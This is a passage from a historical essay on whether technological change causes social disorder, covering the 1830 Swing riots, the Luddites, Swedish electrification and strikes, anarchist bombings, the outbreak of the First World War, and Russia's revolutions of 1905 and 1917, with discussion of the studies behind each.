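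News of the riots travelled mainly by word of mouth. Parishes near a fair had more riots the week after it, but only if there had been riots near the fair. Being near a coach stop or a town with a newspaper made no difference. Most labourers could not read, and newspapers were too expensive for them. The spread of news was therefore important in 1830, as it had been in the 1640s, but this time it did not depend on cheap print. Arrests reduced rioting in the parish where they took place but not in neighbouring parishes.

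*The Interaction of Structural Factors and Diffusion in Social Unrest* (Aidt and Leon-Ablan, 2021) gives contagion a much larger role. It compares the total number of riots in each parish and estimates that every riot with a local cause led to 3.15 more elsewhere. The week-by-week study puts the long-run figure at only 0.13 on average. The larger number probably includes some riots that resulted from causes neighbouring parishes shared. Aidt and Leon-Ablan controlled for twelve local factors, including the type of farming, but not for threshing machines. If machines were common across a district, their effects could look like contagion.

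Contagion and machines can both explain the same riots. A machine could start a riot that then spread to parishes without one, making the machine indirectly responsible for those riots too. This may be another reason why the soil estimate per machine is so high, since neighbouring parishes tend to have similar soil. Aidt and Leon-Ablan found that enclosure had no direct link to the number of riots but made it easier for riots to spread into a parish. Craftsmen, traders and people who organised petitions also helped riots to spread but do not seem to have started them.

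### Harvests, poor relief and revolution abroad

The harvest failed in 1829, and the spring and summer of 1830 were unusually wet. This helps explain why the riots began in 1830, even though threshing machines had been spreading for twenty years. It explains less about where they happened, because wheat was expensive throughout England.

Parishes paid relief to the poor out of a local property tax, and many used it to top up low wages. According to Aidt and Leon's *Structural factors or contagion?*, an earlier version of the study of local causes, relief made up about a fifth of a farm labourer's income on average. Labourers lost their right to it if they moved to another parish, so many stayed where there was no winter work. The rioters wanted higher wages, more work and an end to mixing relief with pay. A royal commission that later asked about the causes of the riots attributed 300 of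 410 cases to low wages and unemployment, and the other 110 to agitators or beer shops. These answers are consistent with Caprettini and Voth, because low wages and unemployment were partly effects of the machines.

News from abroad probably had little influence on the labourers. A revolution in Paris overthrew Charles X at the end of July 1830, days before the first riots in Kent. Aidt and Franck (2015), in *Democratization under the Threat of Revolution*, doubt that the rioters knew about it when the riots began, and think it unclear whether they had heard by November. Wealthier people certainly had, and the news made them more afraid of the riots.

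### Did the riots bring about the Reform Act?

The Reform Act of 1832 gave seats in Parliament to the new industrial cities and roughly doubled the electorate, though only to between 4 and 6 per cent of the population. The Whigs supported reform and the Tories opposed it, and the 1831 general election was in effect a referendum on the issue. The riots took place between the 1830 and 1831 elections, and Aidt and Franck used this timing to test whether fear of revolution changed people's votes.

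Across the 244 English constituencies, each extra riot within 10 kilometres raised the share of seats won by reformers by 0.47 percentage points, allowing for earlier results. Riots more than 50 kilometres away had no clear effect. The number of riots in an area also did not predict how it had voted in 1830, before they started, so the rioting areas were not simply the ones that already favoured reform.

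The reformers' average share rose from 42.9 to 56.6 per cent between the two elections. Aidt and Franck say the riots explain about half of this increase, but by their own calculation the riots raised the share to 48.1 per cent, which accounts for only 38 per cent of it. Their other methods give larger estimates. One uses walking distance from Sevenoaks, where the riots began, as an instrumental variable. That estimate could be wrong if opinion in the south-east was changing for other reasons, although the 1830 results show no sign of that.

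Members of Parliament reacted differently. In March 1831, before the election, the Commons passed the bill by 302 votes to 301. Aidt and Franck, in *What Motivates an Oligarchic Elite to Democratize?*, found that rural riots had no influence on how members voted. Urban unrest had some influence, but petitions and peaceful meetings had more. Most members did not live in the places they represented, so they may never have seen the riots. The prime minister, Earl Grey, had wanted limited reform long before the riots, and described his aim as "reforming to preserve, and not to overthrow". The House of Lords rejected the bill in 1831 and gave way only after further unrest in the towns.

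The Swing riots therefore helped the reformers win an election, but they were only one of several causes of the Act, which did not give the labourers the vote.

### The Luddites and the hand spinners

The Luddites, who broke machines in the Midlands and the north of England from 1811, are better known than the Swing rioters but are a less clear case of new technology causing disorder. In Yorkshire they attacked new shearing frames that replaced skilled cloth finishers. In Nottinghamshire, where the movement began, they mostly broke knitting frames, a type of machine more than two hundred years old. The knitters were protesting against low pay and against employers who used the frames to make cheap, poor-quality stockings. Food was also expensive, and the war with Napoleon had damaged trade. The government made frame-breaking punishable by death and sent thousands of soldiers, and most attacks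 had stopped by 1813.

The mechanisation of spinning destroyed much more work than the threshing machine did, but caused far less trouble. Before the first spinning machines, women all over Britain spun wool, flax and cotton into yarn at home. Schneider, in *A Historical Episode of Job-Destroying Technology*, estimates that spinning employed about 700,000 people around 1770, or 8 per cent of the population. By 1830, output per worker had risen more than a hundredfold and hand spinning had almost disappeared. The new textile factories employed less than 1 per cent of the population in 1851, and more than half of those workers were men and boys.

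Schneider had no unemployment statistics for the period, so he used more than 200 written sources, including replies from 1,563 parishes to an 1834 government survey. A third of these parishes reported little or irregular work for women, and another 14 per cent reported none. Sixty years earlier, work for women had been widely available. Spinners and their families destroyed some machines in the 1770s, and a pamphlet proposed taxing the machines in 1780, but nothing on the scale of the Swing riots followed.

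One reason may be that spinners lost their work gradually. Machines took over cotton spinning first and wool and flax later, and many spinners lost part of their income before they lost all of it. *The Industrial Revolution*, an older economic history, describes spinners at Pucklechurch, near Bristol, who had to produce finer thread for the same money while the less skilled lost their work. But threshing machines also took decades to spread, so gradual change cannot be the whole explanation.

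Some families gained as well as lost from mechanised spinning. Factories produced so much cheap yarn that demand for weavers soared in the 1780s and their earnings rose, as Allen shows in *The hand-loom weaver and the power loom*. A household in which the wife had spun and the husband wove might have been no worse off. But the many spinners who lived far from any weaving district did not benefit, and weavers gained only until power looms replaced them too. Kishtainy (2025), in *A New Industrial Revolution?*, cites Friedrich Engels's account of Manchester hand-loom weavers working eighteen hours a day for collapsing wages.

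The way people worked probably also affected whether they rioted. Spinners worked alone at home, fitting spinning around other jobs, and the machines that replaced them were often in mills many miles away. Threshers were men who worked together, lost their wages in the same months and knew which farmer had bought the machine, so they could walk to his barn and break it. Women were willing to riot and often took part in protests over food prices, but those protests had targets close at hand.

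The loss of spinning may have contributed to the Swing riots sixty years later. In farming villages without factories, families that had lived on a man's wages and a woman's spinning came to depend on his wages alone. The threshing machine then cut his winter earnings by up to half. Nobody has tested whether parishes that had lost more spinning work rioted more often in 1830.

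## Strikes, bombs and war in Europe, 1870–1914

Threshing machines and spinning mills changed a few occupations in a country where most people could not vote. The second industrial revolution, from about 1870 to 1914, spread electricity, steel, chemicals, engines and mass production. It changed far more of the economy, at a time when ordinary people were gaining political power. It is the other main example for those who think new technology brings disorder, because it ended in a world war.

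### Faster change and mass politics

Britain, Germany, France and Belgium together made less than 400,000 tons of steel in 1870 and about 32 million tons in 1913, an increase of nearly 11 per cent a year. Electric motors supplied just under 5 per cent of the power in American factories in 1899 and 55 per cent in 1919, according to *Engines of Power* (2021). Berlin grew from about 800,000 people in 1871 to two million in 1910. The *Petit Journal* of Paris claimed five million readers in 1899, according to the magazine Overland. In seventeenth-century England, only the number of pamphlets changed this quickly.

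Politics also came to involve more people. In 1871 the new German Empire gave men over 25 the vote in national elections, and in 1884 Britain extended the vote to about 60 per cent of men. The German Social Democrats, officially committed to replacing capitalism, won a third of the vote in 1912 and became the largest party in the national parliament. Nationalists recruited on a large scale too. The German Defence League, founded in 1912 to demand a bigger army, grew to 360,000 affiliated members, according to *Land armaments in Europe, 1866-1914* (Stevenson, 2016).

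Some conservatives protected themselves by bargaining over the election rules. In Sweden they expected universal suffrage to put them in a minority, so many of them asked for proportional elections, as *Phragmén's and Thiele's election methods* (2016) describes. In 1909 parliament adopted proportional elections and gave nearly all men the vote.

### Electricity and strikes in Sweden

Sweden had no coal of its own but many large rivers, and hydroelectric power spread quickly. The share of parishes connected to an electricity grid rose from under 5 per cent in 1906 to over 40 per cent by 1916. In the same years Sweden became one of the most strike-prone industrial countries. In *More Power to the People*, Molinder, Karlsson and Enflo (2021) used records of strikes in 2,470 parishes to test whether electricity was a cause.

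Growing industrial towns would probably have had both more electricity and more strikes in any case, so the researchers looked for a natural experiment. The state built large power stations at Olidan in the west and Älvkarleby in the east, mainly because of the waterfalls there, and planned a line to join them. Parishes in between gained access to cheap power because of their location. The study includes 192 connected parishes within 60 kilometres of a straight line between the stations. Around 1900, these parishes were about the same size as others and had slightly more strikes, though the difference could easily be chance.

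Molinder and colleagues then compared changes in strikes in these parishes with changes elsewhere. In simplified form, they estimated

100 × ln(1 + strikes) = β × connected + parish effect + period effect + county-by-period effect + controls

The parish effect accounts for permanent features of a place, and the county-by-period effect accounts for regional events such as a slump. The estimate of β was about 11, which they describe as an 11 per cent rise in strikes. However, they added one to each count to include parishes with no strikes, so the 11 per cent applies to the count plus one. A parish with the average of 0.3 strikes would have had about 0.15 more over a four-year period, an increase of half, or one extra strike for every seven connected parishes. On another measure, the chance of having any strike rose by 8 percentage points.

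Most of the extra strikes were demands for a share of the gains. Strikes for higher wages rose by almost 10 per cent on the same scale, and strikes against layoffs or wage cuts by only 3 per cent. The whole dataset, which begins in 1891, records just two strikes that openly opposed new machinery. Connected parishes gained jobs overall, with a labour force about 11 per cent larger, while the share of people in farming fell by 2.3 percentage points. Strikes increased in industry and services, where employers were hiring, but not measurably in farming, where electric motors were replacing labourers. Employers who had invested in expensive machines also lost more when a strike left the machines idle, which gave workers more bargaining power.

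This evidence has two weaknesses. First, the estimates for the two kinds of strike are so imprecise that the difference between them could be due to chance. Second, parishes connected by other power lines received the same technology but had no clear increase in strikes. Something else about the land between the two stations may therefore have been responsible, although the other parishes are a poorer test because their connections depended more on local conditions.

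Electric motors took over threshing and other jobs on Swedish farms, but the labourers did not riot as those in Kent had in the Swing riots of 1830. Growing industries could employ some of them, which fits Caprettini and Voth's finding that threshing machines were less strongly linked to riots near manufacturing towns. Swedish farm labourers also had no lasting national union until 1918, so some may have been discontented but too weak to strike.

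A strike is not social disorder unless it turns violent, and the Swedish statistics do not record violence. Some violence did occur, as in 1908, when radicals bombed a ship in Malmö that housed British strikebreakers. The largest conflict, in 1909, began as a lockout and grew into a general strike of more than 300,000 workers. The workers lost and their unions took years to recover, but Sweden had no revolution.

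### Dynamite and the anarchists

Dynamite, which Alfred Nobel invented in 1866, let one person wreck a building. Anarchists wanted to abolish the state, and some hoped that attacks on rulers and the rich, which they called "propaganda by the deed", would inspire a general revolt. Jensen (2014), describing his book *The Battle against Anarchist Terrorism*, compares the fear of dynamite to the later fear of the atomic bomb.

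The number of victims was much smaller than this comparison suggests. Outside Russia, attacks by real or supposed anarchists killed more than 220 people and injured over 750 between 1878 and 1914 (Jensen 2015, *Anarchist Terrorism and Global Diasporas, 1878–1914*). That is about six deaths a year. The toll in Russia rose steeply after the revolution of 1905.

Even the most famous attacks did not depend on dynamite. Assassins stabbed President Carnot of France in 1894 and Empress Elisabeth of Austria in 1898, and shot the prime minister of Spain in 1897, the king of Italy in 1900 and President McKinley of the United States in 1901. Bombs were more dangerous in crowds. In 1893 an anarchist killed twenty people at the Barcelona opera house, but he used a type of bomb that dated from the 1850s, before dynamite.

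Mass newspapers made the threat seem larger. The *Petit Journal* put the opera house bombing on the front page of its illustrated supplement. *The International Campaign Against Anarchist Terrorism, 1880–1930s* (Jensen, 2009) argues that newspapers linked unrelated crimes into a story of a worldwide conspiracy that did not exist. The British press described Indian nationalists as anarchists. Governments, the public and some anarchists believed the story, and those anarchists were eager to live up to it.

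States responded with laws against explosives and anarchist associations, professional bodyguards for their leaders, and networks of informers abroad. In 1898 European governments met in Rome for the first international conference on terrorism, where police chiefs privately agreed to exchange more information. In 1904 ten governments signed a secret agreement in St Petersburg on deporting and tracking anarchists. This police work prevented some attacks but caused others. Joan Rull, a paid informer in Barcelona, planted bombs that he was supposed to help find. A former informer shot at the king of Belgium with a revolver he had bought with Italian police money.

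Anarchist attacks declined in France and Italy after about 1900 but continued in Spain. Jensen attributes the decline mostly to politics. Giovanni Giolitti, who dominated Italian government in these years, tolerated unions and strikes and tried to deny attackers publicity. Spain's police tortured prisoners, which created martyrs and led to revenge attacks. In 1909, police and soldiers killed at least 200 people during an uprising in Barcelona. The government then executed a well-known anarchist teacher, which provoked protests across Europe. Britain, which had the world's largest union movement, mostly avoided anarchist violence.

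These countries differed in many ways, including the quality of their police, so the comparison cannot prove that unions made the difference. But all of them had dynamite and cheap newspapers, so neither explains why Spain did worse.

### Did railway timetables cause the First World War?

On 28 June 1914 Gavrilo Princip, a Bosnian Serb nationalist, shot Archduke Franz Ferdinand, heir to the throne of Austria-Hungary, in Sarajevo. Austria-Hungary blamed Serbia and, with German support, declared war on it a month later. Russia backed Serbia and ordered general mobilisation on 30 July. Germany declared war on Russia on 1 August and on Russia's ally France two days later. Britain declared war on Germany on 4 August, after German troops invaded Belgium.

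In *War by Timetable* (1969), the historian A. J. P. Taylor blamed the speed of the final week on railways. Armies mobilised by calling up millions of reservists and carrying them to the frontier by train. France alone needed about 10,000 trains, according to Stevenson, cited in Paul Ham's *War by train timetable*. An army that was ready first could attack one that was still assembling. Germany expected to fight France and Russia at the same time, and planned to defeat France before Russia's slower army was ready. Once Russia began to mobilise, each day Germany waited made its plan less likely to work. The plan also required German troops to seize the Belgian fortress of Liège almost immediately, so for Germany mobilising meant invading a neutral country. Taylor argued that nobody could stop such a plan without ruining it, according to the summary in The National Archives' *Railways and the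 mobilisation for war in 1914*.

The German generals did feel this pressure. Helmuth von Moltke, the chief of the general staff, wrote on 28 July that the military situation was becoming "from day to day more unfavorable". But the plans were less rigid than Taylor thought. On 1 August the Kaiser, who briefly believed France would stay neutral, asked Moltke to send the whole army east against Russia. Moltke said it was impossible, but the head of the army's railway section later published a detailed account of how he could have done it. *War Planning 1914*, edited by Richard Hamilton and Holger Herwig, describes planners who constantly revised their plans, reversed decisions at the last minute and sometimes improvised major changes.

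The political scientist Marc Trachtenberg raises a further objection in *New Light on 1914?*, a forum by Jervis, Trachtenberg and colleagues (2017). Governments had paid remarkably little attention to what a settlement might contain, and only began to look for one when mobilisation made war seem likely, whereas Taylor's account implies that diplomats were close to a settlement when the soldiers overtook them. Germany had assumed that Russia was bluffing. When the chancellor, Theobald von Bethmann Hollweg, learned on 29 July that Russia had mobilised against Austria-Hungary, he told the Austrians in the middle of the night to accept negotiations. Russia's general mobilisation then ended that effort. The same preparations therefore pushed governments towards both compromise and war, and Trachtenberg thinks they could easily have led to compromise instead. Slower mobilisation might have given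 the diplomats another week, but it would also have removed much of their reason to hurry.

### New weapons and the arms race

Military spending by Europe's six great powers rose by about half between 1908 and 1913. New technology was central to the naval race between Britain and Germany, which were both building dreadnoughts, a new type of battleship. But that race was slowing by 1914, and Stevenson argues that the competition on land did more to cause the war. Continental armies probably spent less than a quarter of their budgets on equipment. Aircraft and machine guns added little to the total, and the armies put most of their effort into training more men and getting them to the front faster.

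Stevenson compares this with two earlier arms races on land.

| Land arms race | Role of new technology | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| 1866–1870 | Largest: breech-loading guns, steel artillery and railways | War between France and Prussia |
| 1887–1893 | Moderate: repeating rifles and smokeless powder | No war |
| 1910–1914 | Smallest: mainly more men and faster mobilisation | European war |

Three cases are too few to establish a pattern, but they do not support the idea that newer weapons make an arms race more dangerous. Stevenson thinks the danger is greatest when one side is about to overtake the other. In 1914 German generals believed they could still win, but Russia was enlarging its army and building railways that would carry its troops to the front up to 30 per cent faster by 1917 or 1918. Germany would have struggled to keep up, because its budget was in deficit and its last army increase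 had needed a special wealth tax, passed with Socialist votes. France and Russia felt strong enough to stop backing down. Stevenson considers the arms race a necessary but not sufficient condition of the war.

Railways were therefore important in 1914, but by then they were an old technology. Germany was alarmed because Russia planned to build more of them. Mitchell (1992), in *The Great Train Race*, similarly finds that railways quickened the competition between France and Germany without leading directly to war.

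### Fischer, Clark and the decisions of July

In the 1960s the German historian Fritz Fischer argued that Germany bore the main responsibility for the war. He thought its leaders wanted to fight before Russia finished rearming and hoped an aggressive foreign policy would strengthen an unstable regime at home. If so, technology may have played an indirect role, because industry had created the large working class that voted for the Social Democrats. Trachtenberg accepts that fear of Russia was important but thinks Fischer's documents do not support the domestic motive. Dale Copeland and Stephen Schuker, replying to Trachtenberg in the same forum, defend Fischer's main conclusion. Copeland argues that Germany preferred a continental war to a limited punishment of Serbia, and that France and Russia mobilised because they believed a German attack was coming.

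Christopher Clark spread the responsibility more widely in *The Sleepwalkers* (2012). He emphasised Serbia's ambition to unite all Serbs, including those in Austria-Hungary, and the Russian and French support that made this ambition dangerous. He argued that Austria-Hungary had real grievances and that several governments took reckless risks.

Historians are unlikely to settle who was to blame, but both accounts attribute the war to the choices of a few ministers, monarchs and generals. The alliances then turned a Balkan quarrel into a European one. According to 1914-1918-online's *July Crisis 1914*, all the great-power governments had come to fear that a major war was inevitable, which made compromise seem less worthwhile.

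Eugene Scherbakov puts more weight on technology in Carnegie Corporation's *What the First World War Can Teach Us about Misjudging Tech* (2020). He argues that technological and social change had outpaced the political imagination of Europe's rulers. His argument fits their expectations of the fighting better than their decisions in July 1914. German officers had followed Russia's railway plans closely and understood what they meant, but they were much worse at predicting what would happen when large armies met machine guns.

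### The scale of the killing

Technology had a far greater effect on the war than on its outbreak. In 1870 the German states mobilised about 1.2 million men. Between 1914 and 1918 Germany mobilised about 13 million, and factories and railways kept them supplied for four years. Van Evera (1984) notes that Europeans had failed to learn from the wars since 1860 that defenders had the advantage. Attackers had to cross open ground on foot under fire from machine guns and artillery, while defenders could bring up reserves by train. When the German advance failed in September 1914, both sides dug trenches and tried to break the deadlock with more shells and then poison gas. Britain's blockade cut Germany off from the imported nitrates it used for explosives, but German chemists had learned to make nitrates from nitrogen in the air.

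By a common estimate, the First World War killed about 20 million soldiers and civilians and wounded a similar number. Scherbakov's figure of 40 million deaths seems to combine deaths and injuries. France lost about 1.4 million soldiers, or 3.5 per cent of its population, and Germany about 2 million, or 3 per cent. Pikes, muskets and disease had killed a little under 4 per cent of England's people during its civil wars, although that figure includes civilians and covers a longer period. A country could therefore suffer losses on that scale without industrial technology, but industrial technology allowed several countries to suffer them at once.

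### The long peace of 1871–1914

Most of the second industrial revolution took place in peacetime. The European great powers did not fight each other between 1871 and 1914, although they fought wars in their colonies and Russia fought the Ottoman Empire and Japan. Much of western Europe was also fairly calm at home. After the French army crushed the Paris Commune, a revolutionary city government, in 1871, France, Germany, Britain and Sweden had no revolutions or civil wars before 1914. In all four, fast change coincided with order, at least in those years.

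Railways cannot explain why the peace ended when it did, because armies were already using them before it began. In 1870, Prussia moved nearly half a million men to the French frontier in 11 days, according to HistoryNet. The earlier record does not suggest that faster change brought more wars either. The great powers also stayed at peace with each other from 1815 to 1854, when industry was growing more slowly, and then fought four wars in the next seventeen years.

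A long peace does not prove that the risk of war was low. If the chance of a great-power war had been 2 per cent every year, the chance of 43 peaceful years in a row would have been 0.98⁴³, or about 42 per cent. At 5 per cent a year, it would still have been 11 per cent. The risk may also have risen towards the end. Major crises broke out in 1905, 1908, 1911 and 1912, and each led to more military preparations than the one before.

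But governments settled those crises, as they had settled earlier ones under similar military pressures. In 1887, as in 1914, German generals feared that France and Russia would overtake them, and Moltke's uncle, who then held the same post, wanted to attack Russia first. Chancellor Otto von Bismarck refused, as he had in 1875 when the elder Moltke proposed a preventive war against France. Stevenson finds that in the spring of 1914 German leaders were still considering more railways, fortresses and conscripts as alternatives to war.

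## Russia's industrialisation and its revolutions of 1905 and 1917

Russia was the least industrial of the great powers that went to war in 1914, and the first to have a revolution. It had also industrialised quickly over the previous 25 years, so people who blame disorder on rapid change and those who blame it on backwardness can both cite Russia as evidence.

### Witte's factories

Sergei Witte, finance minister from 1892 to 1903, wanted industry so that Russia could remain a great power. *Financing Late Industrialization* (Suesse and Grigoriadis, 2025) describes how he protected factories with tariffs, sold government bonds abroad and tied the rouble to gold to attract foreign investors. He also had the State Bank lend to industry at low interest. The government was building the Trans-Siberian Railway, and Russia's railways roughly doubled in length between 1890 and 1904. Industrial output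 grew by 8 to 9 per cent a year in the 1890s, faster than in Germany or Japan.

Suesse and Grigoriadis compared factories at different distances from the same State Bank branch. The closer factories, whose owners could get loans more easily, grew faster and bought more machinery, so Witte's credit seems to have worked. Poor people probably paid for much of it, because most taxes fell on everyday goods.

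The country as a whole changed more slowly. According to *New Russian Economic History* (Zhuravskaya, Guriev and Markevich, 2024), income per head in 1913 was about 1.5 times its 1860 level, and steady growth began only in the 1890s. Even if all the increase came after 1890, income per head grew by less than 2 per cent a year. Farming still produced more than half of national income, and Russian incomes fell from 30 to 27 per cent of British ones.

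Russia had only about 2.4 million industrial workers in 1914, roughly 1.4 per cent of its population, according to *The Problem of Social Stability in Urban Russia, 1905-1917 (Part One)* (Haimson, 1964). But by Leon Trotsky's figures, 41 per cent of Russian industrial workers were in plants with more than 1,000 employees, compared with 18 per cent in the United States. The Putilov engineering works in St Petersburg employed more than 12,000 people in 1905, so a dispute at one firm could bring a crowd onto the streets of the capital.

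### The revolution of 1905

The boom ended in 1899, when foreign investment dried up. St Petersburg share prices fell by 45 per cent and heavy industry went into recession. In *From financial crisis to revolution*, Lychakov (2019) argues that the response to the crisis favoured investors and large firms, while wages lagged behind and employers demanded harder work. Strikes became more common, but few workers wanted a revolution. In 1903, 91.5 per cent of strikers made purely economic demands. Many workers still trusted Tsar Nicholas II and treated "socialism" as a dirty word.

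In 1904 Russia went to war with Japan over Manchuria and Korea, and it was soon losing. On 9 January 1905 by the Russian calendar (22 January in western Europe), more than 140,000 workers marched to the Winter Palace with a petition for an eight-hour day, better pay and freedom of speech. Troops opened fire and killed about 200 of them, and the day became known as Bloody Sunday.

The shootings turned scattered strikes into a revolution. Over the following months strikes hit 90 per cent of factories, peasants attacked estates, and the crew of the battleship *Potemkin* mutinied. In October railway workers helped start a general strike that stopped trains across the empire. Nicholas then issued the October Manifesto, which promised civil liberties and an elected parliament, the Duma. But in December the government used the railways to send a guards regiment from St Petersburg to crush an armed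 rising in Moscow.

The war discredited the government, and conscription also caused unrest. In *When the War Sparks Unrest*, Novikov uses differences in conscription between provinces and years to show this effect, which was especially strong after Russia's defeat. But most soldiers stayed loyal, and the government had regained control by the middle of 1907. That June, Nicholas dismissed the second Duma and changed the election rules in favour of landowners, according to a Hoover Institution study.

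### Was Russia becoming more stable before 1914?

Historians known as optimists think Russia was becoming more stable until the First World War reversed this. Alexander Gerschenkron argued that industrial growth after 1910 was more balanced than it had been under Witte, and that Russian workers were turning to ordinary trade unionism, as workers in Austria and Belgium had done. Leonard Schapiro thought that by 1914 the Bolsheviks, the more radical wing of Russia's Marxist party, were isolated and close to collapse. A recent essay, *Imperial Russia Was Doing Fine Without the Soviets*, makes the economic case for this view.

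Haimson disagreed. He accepted that workers had been quiet after 1907, but argued that the quiet ended in April 1912, when troops shot striking miners in the Lena goldfields of Siberia. He based his case partly on reports by government factory inspectors.

| Year | Strikers | Strikers listed as political |
|---|---|---|
| 1905 | 2,863,000 | 1,083,000 |
| 1907 | 740,000 | 522,000 |
| 1910 | 47,000 | 4,000 |
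| 1911 | 105,000 | 8,000 |
| 1912 | 725,000 | 550,000 |
| 1913 | 887,000 | 502,000 |
| 1914 | 1,337,000 | 986,000 |

The number of strikers recorded for 1905 is larger than the whole industrial labour force of 1910, so inspectors must have counted many people more than once. Haimson thinks they missed at least a fifth of strikers in the later years. 1914-1918-online's *Labour Movements, Trade Unions and Strikes (Russian Empire)* notes that the line between political and economic strikes was blurred. A pay dispute could become political when the police arrived, and Haimson points out that workers also used pay disputes as an excuse for political protest.

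Almost all the strikes of 1914 took place before the war. Haimson assigns 982,810 of that year's political strikers to its first six months, which leaves 2,845 for the rest of the year. His "six months" must run into July, because more than 110,000 workers joined a strike in St Petersburg that month. The strike began after police attacked a meeting at the Putilov works. Strikers built barricades out of telegraph poles and overturned trams, and fought the police for days. The Bolsheviks had called for the strike, but when they tried to end it, the strikers ignored them. Order returned on 15 July, four days before Germany declared war.

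Haimson attributes the militancy partly to the backgrounds of the new workers. The labour force in St Petersburg had grown by about half since 1910. Some recruits were young townspeople who were not yet adults at the time of the defeat of 1905, and many more were peasants with fresh grievances about land. The Bolsheviks appealed to both groups and took over most of the city's union boards from their more moderate rivals, the Mensheviks. But the Donbas coalfield also filled up with former peasants and remained calmer, so Haimson attributes part of the militancy to Bolshevik agitators. In his account, rapid industrial growth was not enough by itself to cause it.

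The strikes are strong evidence against Gerschenkron's view that the labour movement was becoming moderate, but weaker evidence that the monarchy was about to fall. St Petersburg supplied about half of the strikers in the six months Haimson cites, and almost two-thirds of those in political strikes, so much of his evidence concerns one city. Union members made up less than 5 per cent of industrial workers, and three of the seven members of the Bolsheviks' city committee were police agents. Students and professionals had joined the workers in 1905, but they did not in July 1914, and the trams in the city centre ran as usual. Haimson sees this as a sign that society was splitting apart, but the workers' isolation also helped the police to contain the strike.

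Kowalski describes how Nicholas also alienated educated liberals by trying to take back powers he had granted in 1905. This is further evidence of a political crisis in 1914, but the army still obeyed orders then.

### Peasants, reform and sugar factories

More than 80 per cent of the population lived outside towns, as Jacobin's *The 1917 Peasant Revolutions* (2017) points out, so an account based only on factory strikes leaves out most of the country. The peasants' main grievance was land, and much of it dated from 1861, when Alexander II freed the serfs, partly because he feared they would otherwise free themselves.

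Finkel, Gehlbach and Olsen (2015), in *Does Reform Prevent Rebellion?*, tested whether the reform kept the peace. They took 3,615 peasant disturbances in 45 provinces from a chronicle of the years 1851 to 1871. They then compared serfs with peasants on state and royal land, whom the reform did not directly affect. For each group they estimated

expected disturbances = population × exp(α + β₁x + β₂y)

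where x is 1 in 1861 and 1862 and otherwise 0, and y is 1 in later years and otherwise 0. For refusals to work, pay or accept the terms of freedom, β₁ among the serfs was 2.104. Since exp(2.104) is about 8.2, refusals rose by 720 per cent. Theft and violence roughly quadrupled. Neither increased among the other peasants in those two years, and after 1862 the former serfs' disturbances fell back to about their old level.

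Soviet historians compiled the chronicle to show a long peasant struggle, and officials reported unrest more often in the years around the reform. But both problems should have affected the two groups of peasants similarly. The result also holds when Finkel and colleagues use only one archive, which consists mostly of political police records.

The reform disappointed the people it was supposed to help. Peasants had to buy land they already considered theirs, often with payments spread over 49 years. The state had too few officials to divide up the estates, so it let the nobles draft the terms. In a later book, Finkel and Gehlbach argue that weak states often face this problem because they have to rely on local people who benefit from the existing order. The reform is an example of state strain, but it had little to do with new technology. Its effects were still visible in 1917, when peasant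 unrest was more common in provinces where serfdom had been widespread and where the soil was fertile.

Industry worsened the conflict over land in some places and eased it in others. *Land Inequality, Industrialization and Unrest* (Kofanov, 2020) compares districts across European Russia from 1879 to 1904. Districts with one standard deviation more food-processing workers had 13 to 20 per cent more peasant unrest, while those with one standard deviation more textile workers had 9 to 18 per cent less. Textile mills offered jobs and brought most of their cotton from elsewhere, whereas sugar refineries needed beet fields nearby, so landlords stopped renting that land to peasants.

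A revolt in 1902 illustrates this mechanism. It began on a huge estate in Poltava province, in what is now Ukraine, and spread to 174 villages, according to Kofanov's *Peasants, Industrialization, and Conflict*. Peasants took grain and tools, and at one sugar refinery they wrecked the machines they could not carry away. Unlike the English threshers of 1830, whose winter work had been taken over by a machine, these peasants had lost land to a crop. However, the pattern across Russia becomes much weaker when Kofanov compares each district only with itself over time, so some other difference between districts may explain part of it.

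Pyotr Stolypin, prime minister from 1906 to 1911, hoped to calm the villages by letting peasants leave the commune, which held land jointly, and own their plots. Optimists consider this reform very important. *The Stolypin reform and agricultural productivity in late imperial Russia* (Castañeda Dower and Markevich, 2019) finds that peasants who joined their scattered strips into one farm could use better methods, but that land titles alone lowered productivity at first. Haimson thinks the reform also pushed resentful peasants into the cities. In 1917 many communes took back the new private farms.

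### From bread riots to Bolshevik rule

The First World War put far more pressure on the government than the war with Japan had. Russia called up about 15 million men, and nearly two million soldiers died. The government printed money to pay for the fighting, and prices rose several times over. Peasants had little reason to sell grain when there was so little to buy, and the railways were too busy supplying the front to carry enough food to the cities. Strikes almost stopped when the war began but revived in 1915 and 1916.

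On 23 February 1917 women textile workers in Petrograd, as St Petersburg was then called, walked out over the shortage of bread and persuaded metalworkers to join them. Two days later the strike had spread across the city. Nicholas told the army to restore order, and on 26 February soldiers fired into the crowds. The next morning one regiment mutinied, and most of the garrison soon followed. Many of these soldiers were recently conscripted peasants who did not want to shoot civilians or go to the front. Nicholas abdicated on 2 March, after his generals advised him to.

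Duma politicians formed a Provisional Government, while workers and soldiers elected a rival council, the Petrograd Soviet. The new government kept Russia in the war and postponed land reform until the country could elect an assembly. An offensive in June failed, soldiers deserted in large numbers, and peasants began to seize estates. Vladimir Lenin, the Bolshevik leader, had returned from exile in April and was promising peace, land and bread.

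In August General Lavr Kornilov sent troops towards Petrograd. Railway workers held up his trains, and the government let the Bolsheviks arm their supporters to defend the city. By September the Bolsheviks had majorities in the Petrograd and Moscow soviets. On the night of 24–25 October their forces occupied railway stations, bridges and the telephone exchange, and a day later they arrested the government in the Winter Palace. Few people died in the seizure of Petrograd, but the civil war that followed killed several million, mostly through hunger and disease.

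### Why Marxism won in Russia

Karl Marx argued that competition forces factory owners to replace labour with machines, which makes workers poorer and less secure. He thought that factories also bring workers together, so they learn to organise and eventually overthrow the owners. His theory implied that revolution would come first in advanced industrial countries such as Britain or Germany.

Russians were nevertheless early readers of Marx. The censors allowed a Russian translation of *Capital* in 1872, the first in any foreign language, because they thought few people would understand it. In 1883 Georgi Plekhanov, an exile in Geneva, founded the first Russian Marxist group. Other radicals hoped to build socialism on the peasant commune, but Plekhanov insisted that Russia would have to go through capitalism first. The growth of factories under Witte seemed to prove him right, and in the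 1890s students formed study circles with workers. After 1900 exiles printed a newspaper, *Iskra*, and smuggled it into Russia. The Marxists' party split in 1903 because Lenin's Bolsheviks wanted a small, disciplined organisation and the Mensheviks wanted a broader one. From 1912 the Bolsheviks also had a legal daily in St Petersburg, *Pravda*.

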